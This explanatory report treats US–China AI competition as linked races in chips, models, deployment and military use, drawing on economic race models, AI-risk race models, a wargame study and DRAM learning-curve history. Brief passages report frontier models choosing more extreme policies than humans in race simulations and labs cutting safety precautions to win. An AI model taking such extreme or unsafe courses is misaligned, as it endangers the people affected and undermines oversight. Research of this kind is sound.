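# AI competition as a chain of races in chips, models, deployment and military use

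## The four stages and how a lead could pass between them

Competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among states and companies to build capable AI systems and to gain wealth and military strength from them. The United States and China are the strongest competitors. Their rivalry is easier to follow when divided into four linked stages: making and owning advanced chips, training models on those chips, deploying the models at home and abroad, and putting them to military use. Politicians often describe it as a single race, but a country can lead at one stage and trail at another. How much a lead at one stage helps at the next affects what a government gains by restricting a rival's access to chips, and what a company or country would lose by slowing down for safety.

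### Chips

The chip stage turns capital, machinery and engineering skill into compute, the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train and run models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips and outsource their manufacture. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced ones, according to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs. The chips provide usable compute only once cloud companies and AI developers install them in data centres.

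Several steps along the way are chokepoints, where so few suppliers operate that they can cut others off. The Dutch company ASML supplies almost all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Those machines contain American components, which gives Washington a say over Dutch export licences. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which the electronics industry needs. Governments use such positions to impose export controls, which limit the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or computing access to other countries.

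A country's companies can also use chips located abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US export law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access in November 2026.

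### Models

Model developers combine compute with data, research talent and algorithms. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, or weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

Training a model has a large upfront cost, while generating a single answer costs very little. But the balance is shifting toward inference, because agents use far more of it to carry out long tasks than chatbots use to reply. Späth cites an estimate that inference made up about a quarter of data-centre demand in 2025 and will overtake training by 2030. A country with plenty of chips can therefore both train bigger models and serve more users with whatever models it has.

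AI models are unusually easy to copy. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others keep the weights private and sell access, but a rival can still train its own model on the outputs, a method called distillation. Even a product launch can show rivals that an approach works. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods private when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

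### Deployment

Deployment needs a model, inference compute and adoption capacity, meaning the money, skills and organisational flexibility to put a new technology to use. It yields revenue, productivity and, abroad, customers who come to depend on the supplier. A country can use AI widely at home without selling much abroad, or the reverse, and popular models need not bring in much income. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reported in *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. The Chinese companies give the weights away and hope to earn from support and integration. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent, though Alibaba may earn little from it.

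### Military use

Military use of AI depends on models and compute, but also on sensor data, weapons and commanders' willingness to rely on the result. Some applications draw heavily on the earlier stages. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a planning and targeting tool that uses Claude, processed, by Späth's account, roughly 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on its busiest day during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Other applications need little data-centre compute once they are in the field. The more advanced Ukrainian drones carry cameras and AI processors and can lock onto a target without a radio link to a pilot. A large lead in data-centre compute should help a great deal with systems like Maven and much less with these drones.

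### Overlap and feedback

For any single model, the four stages come in order, since somebody has to make the chips before anybody can train on them. But a country works on all four at once, and each stage affects the others.

Revenue from deploying models helps pay for chips. Anthropic counts revenue and financing among the main American advantages because they fund the next round of compute, and it argues that Chinese laboratories lack both. It also expects models to shorten semiconductor research and development, and models already do some of the research that goes into their successors. Military spending can help fund AI development too. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that Silicon Valley grew out of Cold War defence contracts and suggests that defence spending today could help smaller countries' AI industries reach a competitive scale.

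Feedback can also help the follower. When a company sells access to its best model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. The more widely the company sells access, the harder it is to distinguish these rivals from ordinary customers.

### Across stages and across generations

People who argue over whether an AI lead will last often confuse two questions. One is whether a lead carries over from one stage to another, such as from chips to models. The other is whether it carries over within a stage from one generation of technology to the next, where a generation might be a new memory chip or a model release. In either case, the lead may grow (compounding) or count for little or nothing (a reset).

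A lead can last much longer in one stage than in another. Arbel and Tokson observe that leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing chips, have lasted for decades. These leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing know-how that nobody can learn from a paper. Knowledge about AI models leaks through publications, poached researchers and the products themselves. On this account, a country could stay ahead through many generations of chipmaking tools while repeatedly losing its lead in models.

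Chip analysts tend to state leads as ratios ("ten times the compute") and model analysts as delays ("six months behind"). Two formulas make these comparable. They are bookkeeping devised for the purpose, with no evidence of their own behind them. The first converts a delay into a ratio:

lead ratio = 2^(time lag ÷ doubling time)

When a quantity such as compute doubles at the same steady rate for leader and follower, a lead in quantity can be converted into a lead in time. A leader with ten times the follower's compute is about 3.3 doublings ahead, which is some 40 months if compute doubles every twelve months and 20 if it doubles every six. With a constant lag of six months, the leader has about 1.4 times the follower's compute when the doubling time is a year, and 4 times when it is three months. If the whole field speeds up, a follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind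 and still fall further behind in quantity.

The conversion assumes that the follower follows the same path as the leader, at the same rate, and that the thing being measured has an amount that can double. Compute does, but model capability has no natural unit and test scores stop at 100%, so analysts have to pick a stand-in, such as the compute a developer would need to reach a given score.

The second formula describes pass-through, that is, how strongly a lead ratio at one stage shows up at the next:

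ln(next lead ratio) = β · ln(present lead ratio) + ln(stage factors)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the equation means that the next ratio equals the present ratio raised to the power β, multiplied by the stage factors. These factors cover everything specific to the next stage, such as talent, cheap electricity, distillation, adoption capacity or military doctrine. A value above 1 favours the present leader, and a value below 1 favours the follower. For a starting lead of 10 to 1, the formula gives the following results.

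| β | Stage factors | Lead at the next stage | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | about 16 to 1 | the lead compounds |
| 1 | 1 | 10 to 1 | the lead carries over whole |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 3 to 1 | the lead shrinks |
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 1 | reset |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | about 0.6 to 1 | the follower is now ahead |

Modest differences in β compound over a chain. If β is 0.8 for each of the three links from chips to military use, and stage factors are neutral, a 10-to-1 lead in chips becomes a lead of about 3 to 1 in military use. If β is 1.2, it becomes a lead of more than 50 to 1. The real stages do not form a strict chain, because compute also contributes directly to deployment and military use as inference capacity.

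The same equation applies to successive generations within a stage. With β at 0.5 and neutral factors, a 10-to-1 lead falls to about 1.3 to 1 after three generations. But if the leader also gains a new advantage of 1.5 in every generation, its lead settles at 2.25 to 1. A lasting lead is therefore poor evidence of compounding, because the leader may be earning it again in each generation.

One pair of measurements is not enough to separate β from the stage factors. Suppose one side has a 10-to-1 lead in compute and a 2-to-1 lead in models. Those leads fit both a β of 0.3 with neutral factors and a β of 1 with factors of 0.2. The two cases lead to quite different policy advice, because halving the follower's compute would raise the model lead to about 2.5 to 1 if β is 0.3, and to 4 to 1 if β is 1.

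Governments have already argued over a case of this kind, DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on Nvidia H800s, chips built to a reduced specification so that Nvidia could sell them in China. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared official and public talk about DeepSeek. A US House committee's report treated R1 as a sign that the export controls leaked, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, treated it as proof that controls could not hold Chinese AI back. In terms of the formula, the committee blamed the stage factors and Xinhua claimed that β was low, but R1 alone does not show which explanation is right.

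Ratios also don't show when a model crosses a threshold in capability. Anthropic gives the example of its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Whoever has such a model first can attack systems or repair them before others can, and a lead of a few months may be enough to do so.

### One race, several races, or linked fronts

The Trump administration holds the one-race view. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. The government's *AI Action Plan* web page adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces some of the thinking behind this view to before the administration, when the release of ChatGPT was followed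 by the spread in policy circles of the ideas that human-level AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it lasting dominance. Those ideas amount to a β well above 1, or a threshold that ends the contest. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, however, argues that AI development has no such threshold and that rivals would replicate any breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years.

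Many companies stand to gain from the view that AI is a single race, since the AI Action Plan offers them lighter regulation, faster permits and help with exports. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects endorsements from software firms and business lobbies, including one from Box's chief executive praising the "mission to win the AI race". But the plan is less focused on a single race than its title suggests. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption in large, established organisations rather than a shortage of models, which is a concern about whether a lead in models carries over to deployment.

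Other analysts see several races with different leaders. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argued in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) that an edge in one area does not automatically bring an edge in others. He estimated that American companies had roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, yet judged the difference between the best models already marginal for tasks such as drafting, translation and routine coding. He thinks the likeliest outcome is an "asymmetric" division, with American firms ahead in advanced AI services and Chinese firms gaining ground in cheap models and in AI for machines and factories. Kahl has a stake in the controls on advanced chips, since he served in the administration that introduced them, and he warns against relaxing them. Half a year earlier, Kahl and Mitre had counted at least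 five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including separate ones to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

Chan, in a piece published by Brookings, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at China. He says Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots, where the country's manufacturing base helps them. He attributes this partly to state policy and partly to necessity, because export controls and thinner finances leave them unable to match American spending on compute. In testimony to a House committee the following month, Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers was not human-level AI as such. If the two countries want different things from AI, knowing which has the better models would not tell us which is closer to its goal. Just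 Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) similarly argues that the larger gains go to countries that turn invention into widespread use, an idea the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed into a theory of how great powers rise.

Späth only partly fits this group, because he sees two contests. For the United States and China he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post", with frontier models, compute and talent deciding global dominance. Every other state is in a different contest, because it can obtain good enough AI without building frontier models. He bases this on what he calls the rubber-band dynamic, the tendency of open models to close the gap to the frontier within months. The two halves of his argument are in tension. If open models keep closing the gap, China should be able to catch up too, and the American lead in models would decide little unless short leads matter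 a great deal or compute matters a lot in its own right. Austria's defence ministry co-operated on the analysis, whose conclusion is welcome to a small state.

Anthropic does not think the competition has a finish line, but it does think that leads build on each other. It names four fronts: intelligence (the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic transition). It ranks intelligence first. Compute helps on every front. In Anthropic's account, more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and better models then take over part of the research that produces the next ones. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed this last step, recursive self-improvement, at the center of the debate over US technology controls. Arbel and Tokson concede that it is the strongest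 argument for a durable lead but expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits.

Anthropic's paper says China could still overcome its deficit in intelligence further along the chain by adopting slightly weaker models faster and selling them cheaply around the world. In the formula, this corresponds to a stage factor far enough below 1 to cancel the lead.

Anthropic sells frontier models, and its recommendations (tighter chip controls, action against distillation, promotion of American AI exports) would all hurt its Chinese competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while leading its American rivals. Its position has changed since May. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, now wants developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, but still wants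 America's lead over China to widen over the next three to five years. Global Times, which is Chinese state media and not a neutral judge, accuses him of commercial motives in the title of *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

Apart from motive, Anthropic and Chan disagree about how a shortage of chips affects laboratories. In Chan's view, laboratories that are short of chips learn to do more with less, using models that activate only part of themselves for each request and lower-precision arithmetic that saves memory. He accepts that distillation explains some of their success, but only some. Anthropic answers that better algorithms multiply compute and cannot replace it, and that Chinese models stay within months of American ones largely because of smuggled chips, offshore data centres and distillation. On its account, β is high and evasion hides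 it, so Chinese models should quickly fall further behind once those channels close. If Chan is right about efficiency, they should fall back much less.

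## Formal models of races run in stages

The pass-through formula carries a lead over at a fixed rate and leaves out how rivals react to it. A follower with little hope of winning may stop spending, which turns a small lead into a monopoly. A leader far in front may relax and give the follower another chance to win. Economists have modelled these reactions since around 1980, mostly for patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A stage in these models is any step that a firm must finish before it can begin the next, so building up chips and then training a model on them would be a two-stage race.

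### How a small lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked how large a head start a firm needs to drive out a competitor. In their simplest model, two firms race for one patent and pay for research at a constant rate until they stop. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its accumulated experience. Neither firm can speed up, and a firm that stops cannot return. Research is profitable for a firm working alone, but both firms lose money if both continue to the end.

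Under these assumptions, any head start, however short, settles the race. Both firms lose money at first and come closer to profit as they gain experience, and the leader always breaks even before the follower. From then on the leader will certainly stay, so the follower, still facing a loss, leaves. Both firms foresee this, so the follower never starts. Fudenberg and his co-authors call the result ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. It holds even though discovery is partly luck and the follower would have had a real chance of making the discovery first.

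The follower gives up because it can never overtake the leader. If the race has two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a finished design, a follower can get lucky with the preliminary invention and jump ahead, and the old leader may then quit. Secrecy also makes overtaking possible. In another model, firms advance either one step per period or two steps at more than double the cost, and learn of each other's progress one period late. Firms that are level and not too far from the finish both take two steps per period. A firm one step behind sometimes gambles on catching up and sometimes quits. A firm two steps behind quits at once, and the leader slows to one step per period. As the information delay shrinks, the gap at which a follower still competes also shrinks, until firms race only when they are exactly tied.

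Chip manufacturing fits the no-overtaking assumption better than model training does, because manufacturing know-how builds up slowly, while a model developer can skip ahead with a new training method. But the quitting result also requires that the race lose money for two participants. If a government subsidises its chipmakers for strategic reasons, that condition no longer holds, and they may stay in a race they would otherwise abandon.

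### Effort over a long race

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) let firms choose how hard to work at each point, but the time each step takes is partly random. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both firms work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers had already solved a race of this kind in his Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985). Two firms compete in a tug of war, which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead, and the cost of research rises with the square of its speed. A firm one stage ahead is twice as likely as its rival to complete the next stage first, a firm two stages ahead is four times as likely, and the odds double with every further stage. The follower works half as hard when it is one stage behind as when the firms are level, and an eighth as hard when it is two stages behind.

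Vickers also computed research rates for a race won by the first firm to complete three stages. The table gives these rates, as fractions of the prize V, and the winning chances that follow from them.

| Stages left (leader, rival) | Leader's research rate | Rival's research rate | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
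| 2, 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

A firm that completes the first stage before its rival therefore wins about three times in four. It is no better at research than before, but it is closer to the finish, and its rival tries less hard as a result.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model in a laboratory and found that people mostly did not behave as it predicts. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened. Level competitors did invest more near the end, but so did people who had made progress generally, which the theory does not explain. Discouragement may affect real competitors much less than the model predicts.

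### A two-stage contest with a lead that carries over

A lead in chips also helps in the next stage, because a developer with more compute can run experiments more cheaply or quickly. A simple example can capture this effect. Two players compete in two stages, and only the second stage has a prize, V. In each stage, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as in a raffle.

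Suppose that in stage two the players pay c and d per unit of effort and put in x and y units. The player with cost c has an expected payoff of V·x/(x + y) − c·x, which is highest when V·y/(x + y)² = c. Its rival's expected payoff is highest when V·x/(x + y)² = d. Dividing one condition by the other gives x/y = d/c, so the player with cost c wins with probability p = d/(c + d). Each player spends V·p(1 − p), which leaves the player with cost c an expected payoff of V·p − V·p(1 − p) = V·p².

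Now suppose both players start with a unit cost of 1, and winning stage one cuts the winner's cost to c while the loser's stays at 1. The winner of stage one then expects V·p² and the loser V·(1 − p)², where p is now 1/(1 + c). The players compete in stage one for the difference, V·(2p − 1), and because their costs are still equal, they spend half of it between them.

| Winner's cost in stage two (c) | Stage-one winner's chance of taking V | Total spending in stage one | Total spending in stage two | Both stages |
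|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.50V | 0.50V |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.17V | 0.44V | 0.61V |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.41V | 0.17V | 0.57V |

(The last row adds up only approximately because of rounding.) As more of a lead carries over, a larger share of the spending moves to the first stage. With a complete reset, at c = 1, nobody spends anything on stage one. When the winner's costs fall below about a quarter of the loser's, stage one draws more spending than stage two. Total spending peaks at 0.63V, when the winner's costs fall to a third of the loser's, because winning the first stage is then valuable but the loser can still win the second.

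Heavy spending on chips is therefore a sign that developers expect compute to help them build better models. It is a weak sign, because in practice developers also earn money directly by using chips to serve customers. The exact figures also depend on the raffle rule. If the larger effort always won, a given cost advantage would have a larger effect.

### Many innovations in a row

AI developers compete for one release after another, with no apparent final prize. Vickers (1986), in *The evolution of market structure when there is a sequence of innovations*, asked whether one firm becomes increasingly dominant in such a sequence or the lead keeps changing hands, a pattern he called action-reaction. In his thesis version, two firms bid in each period for a patent on a production method cheaper than any before it. The winner takes the lead, even if it was far behind. Between auctions, both firms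 sell their products, and each firm's profit depends on both firms' costs.

The outcome depends on how the firms compete for customers. Under fierce price competition, the firm with higher costs earns nothing. The leader would lose all its profit if its rival overtook it, so it outbids the rival every time and becomes more dominant. Under milder competition, the trailing firm still earns something, and the two firms may earn more in total when their costs are closer together. In that case the trailing firm always outbids the leader, because its victory would leave the two firms with the newest and second-newest methods, while the leader's victory would leave its rival with an older one.

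Other economists soon complicated this result. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1987), in *Sequential Product Innovation and Industry Evolution*, studied goods that differ in quality and found a condition under which the leader loses its lead even though the firms compete on price. Delbono (1989), in *Market Leadership with a Sequence of History Dependent Patent Races*, allowed for innovations too small for the winner to overtake the leader, so a rival may only narrow the gap gradually. Reinganum, in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, modelled one incumbent against several challengers and found that a more inventive challenger soon replaces it. When Vickers reworked her model with an endless series of equally profitable innovations, the incumbent did no research, since a discovery would only replace profits it was already earning.

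Chinese developers who give away their model weights push the market for ordinary AI services towards fierce price competition, which favours the leader in Vickers's model. But his firms hold patents that nobody can copy, whereas AI developers have matched each other's methods within months. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) include copying in their model in *Competition and Innovation*. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A leader never gets two steps ahead, because when it innovates again its rival automatically learns the previous technology. The leader therefore does no research, and the laggard tries to catch up, sometimes by copying.

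In the model of Aghion and colleagues, stronger competition means that level firms collude less. Level firms then do more research to get ahead of each other, while laggards do less because catching up only brings them into a tougher market. If each innovation halves costs and copying is never free, the model's formulas imply that going from full collusion to none raises a level firm's research rate from 0.71 to 1 and cuts a laggard's from 0.52 to 0.41. The share of time in which one firm is ahead rises from 73% to 83%. Competition can therefore speed up innovation and still widen the average gap between firms.

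They tested this on 311 firms listed in London, using patents from 1973 to 1994 weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased, peaking near the level of competition in the typical industry. To check that competition was the cause, they used outside changes such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the European single market. The average gap between firms and the most productive firm in their industry was also wider where competition was stronger, but that association shrank by two-thirds once they allowed for lasting differences between industries. Their model assumes no firm can lead by more than one step, so it cannot show whether AI leads compound.

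### Racing with a risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) adds a possibility missing from the models above, that a team can cause a disaster by hurrying. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

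A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ is how much skill counts compared with cutting corners.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but its victory also becomes more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where the two effects balance, or full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers this safety level because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from taking a risk. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2.

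| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make things worse in every row, and more information mostly does too. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut corners whenever the runner-up is close.

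Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and at low enmity public information can be safer than private. When skill counts for a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams also reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5% when capabilities are private, but raises it from about 10% to 22% when they are all public.

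With public information, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the runner-up divided by e. The leader can be exactly this careful because a rival would have to cut its own precautions so far to overtake it that the rival would gain nothing. So if a lead in chips carries over to models, the leader can be more careful when training them. The two-stage example suggests a drawback, since the same carry-over makes the contest for chips fiercer.

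The teams in the previous model decide once and never respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If that risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is high, only restraint is an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

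Suppose two firms' profits would grow 10% a year if both raced, safety research moves at half that speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. If both keep to the pace of safety research, their profits grow 5% a year, so both do better by holding back once the yearly risk from racing exceeds 5%. They may still race at somewhat higher risks, because a firm that races ahead alone also takes business from its rival.

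Fudenberg and Koh also implicitly disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. When firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, teams can use information only to decide when to gamble, whereas in a continuing race they can also use it to react to cheating. AI developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the continuing race describes them better.

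*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three laboratories, from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses top human experts in every field. Research speeds up as models improve. In the model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule on how much compute goes into research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

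Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the assumed speed. His calculation therefore shows how much of the hurry the prize for arriving first would have to explain if the race were this fast and dangerous, but it cannot show that the race is. Removing the prize closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The figure falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, and lower still if he first makes each laboratory account for all the danger its speed creates.

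In Gan's model, the laboratories would also slow to the common pace if each published its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry, as in stage one of the two-stage example when c = 1. He adds that real open releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### Experiments and a map of the whole chain

Researchers have also begun to run such races as experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moves a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also pays more in that round, whatever the opponent does. The game ends at random after at least five rounds, and the player who is further ahead receives a prize of 100 units, many times what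 a single round pays. A costly setback is more likely the more often the winner chose unsafe development.

Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, whereas followers in the patent models tend to quit. Much of the difference comes from the game's rules. Research is free, nobody can quit, and the setback strikes only players who win or tie, so those who expect to lose have little to fear from it. Real laggards are probably between these two cases, since a company can run out of money but a state can rarely quit.

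*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same kind of race adopted more extreme policies than people did. This is a reason to be cautious about wargames that use models in place of human players.

Most of these models cover one or two links of the chain from chips to military power. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) map nearly all of it in a causal diagram that runs from chips, electricity, water and skilled workers through data centres to national power. In their account, a country strong in chips can still stall, because power and cooling take years to build and an adversary can attack them. But they assume that a country's total computing capacity determines its national power in AI, and this link most needs evidence. The diagram has no equations yet, but they plan to turn it into a simulation.

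### Simulation games

Games can include theft, elections and war, which the equations leave out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which participants play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. The game began in 2018 as free-form role play and acquired fixed rules in 2019. Its facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. An elicitation expert then questioned the three senior facilitators, and their answers yielded twelve recurring patterns.

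A lead in models often brought no lasting advantage, and several teams tended to reach the most powerful AI at the same time. Cyber-espionage was widespread, and the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Taiwan often came up, and players sometimes used force over it, but it did not decide the outcome. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it.

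Teams split into blocs along national lines, and the losing bloc often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments imposed most of the agreements to slow down, and deception was common even then.

These patterns are weak evidence about the real world. They rest on the memories of three people, with no count of how many games each pattern appeared in. The facilitators run the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and by their own account their fear of an AI race grew while they were running it. The 43 games share facilitators and, largely, a set of rules, so they are not independent tests. The players risked nothing by starting a war. The designers had to decide how easily one team could steal from another and how quickly research turned into capability, so the tendency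 of teams to finish together may come as much from those decisions as from anything about AI.

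## Semiconductor history and whether leaders kept their lead

The chip industry has a long record of how leads fare. Memory chips go through a new generation every three or four years, and researchers have decades of sales figures for them and for the machines that print them. This evidence is mostly about how a lead carries over from one generation to the next within the chip stage, and it is much less useful for judging how a lead in chips carries over to models.

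### Learning curves

When a factory starts making a new chip, up to 90% of the early chips can be defective. Engineers trace the defects by studying one production run after another, and the share can eventually fall below 10%. The result is a learning curve, in which a firm's unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time the total number of units it has made doubles.

Suppose unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm with eight times its rival's cumulative output is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the rival's. An 8-to-1 lead in output becomes a cost lead of about 2 to 1, which gives a β of 0.32 in the pass-through formula. The leader can cut its prices, sell more and move further down the learning curve.

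In the 1980s American chipmakers and officials worried that a temporary subsidy could give Japanese chipmakers a permanent lead. They argued that experience with one memory chip also lowered the cost of later chips.

### What memory makers carried over

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested this claim on DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data, using quarterly prices and the shipments of 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The data cover seven generations of chips, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits), but exclude firms such as IBM that made memory only for their own use.

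Firms keep their production costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market shares. They assumed that each firm chooses its output in the light of its rivals' output, which implies:

unit cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The elasticity of demand is 1.8, so a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.8%. A firm with 36% of the market then has unit costs equal to 80% of the price, and a firm with 9% has unit costs equal to 95%. Unit cost here means the cost of making one more chip today, minus the future savings from the extra experience. Irwin and Klenow then estimated how much these costs varied with a firm's own cumulative output and how much with the output of other firms, at home and abroad.

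Costs fell by an average of 20% for each doubling of experience. The industry had long quoted 28%, a figure that Irwin and Klenow traced to price data from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Firms also learned from each other. Another firm's chip added about 0.3 times as much to a firm's experience as one of its own, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign firms. This reduces the leader's advantage. If the firms with eight units and one unit learn from each other at this rate, the leader's cost is 75% of its rival's instead of 51%. If they also learn from another 20 units made by the rest of the industry, the leader's cost is 87% of its rival's. A government that subsidises its own chipmakers therefore helps foreign ones as well. Irwin and Klenow also found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

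The table gives their estimates for each generation. The last column shows how much experience a firm gained from a chip of the previous generation, relative to a chip of the new one.

| Generation | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Value of one previous-generation chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | no estimate |
| 16K | 28.7% | 0.36 |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 14.0% | about 0 |
| 64K | 22.9% | 0.31, but too imprecise to tell from 0 |
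| 256K | 19.6% | 0 |
| 1M | 18.4% | 0.13 |
| 4M | 18.7% | 0 |
| 16M | 16.0% | 0 |

Only the 16K and 1M chips show a clear benefit of any practical size from experience with the previous generation, and even that benefit fades quickly. Consider two firms that have made eight units and one unit of the old chip, don't learn from each other, and cut costs by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. After each makes eight units of the new chip, the leader's cost advantage shrinks from 49% to 8% if an old chip provides 0.36 times as much experience as a new one, and to 3% if it provides 0.13 times as much. Newcomers could therefore compete. When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven firms entered the DRAM market and five left.

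Some of these estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the learning rate dropped to 1.3% for the 1M chip and rose to 31.5% for the 4M chip, although the average hardly moved. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM makers, found weaker learning after accounting for firms making several products at once. Output also may not be the right measure of experience. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work to reduce defects, and finds that a firm loses some of its knowledge when it moves a new process out of the plant where engineers developed it.

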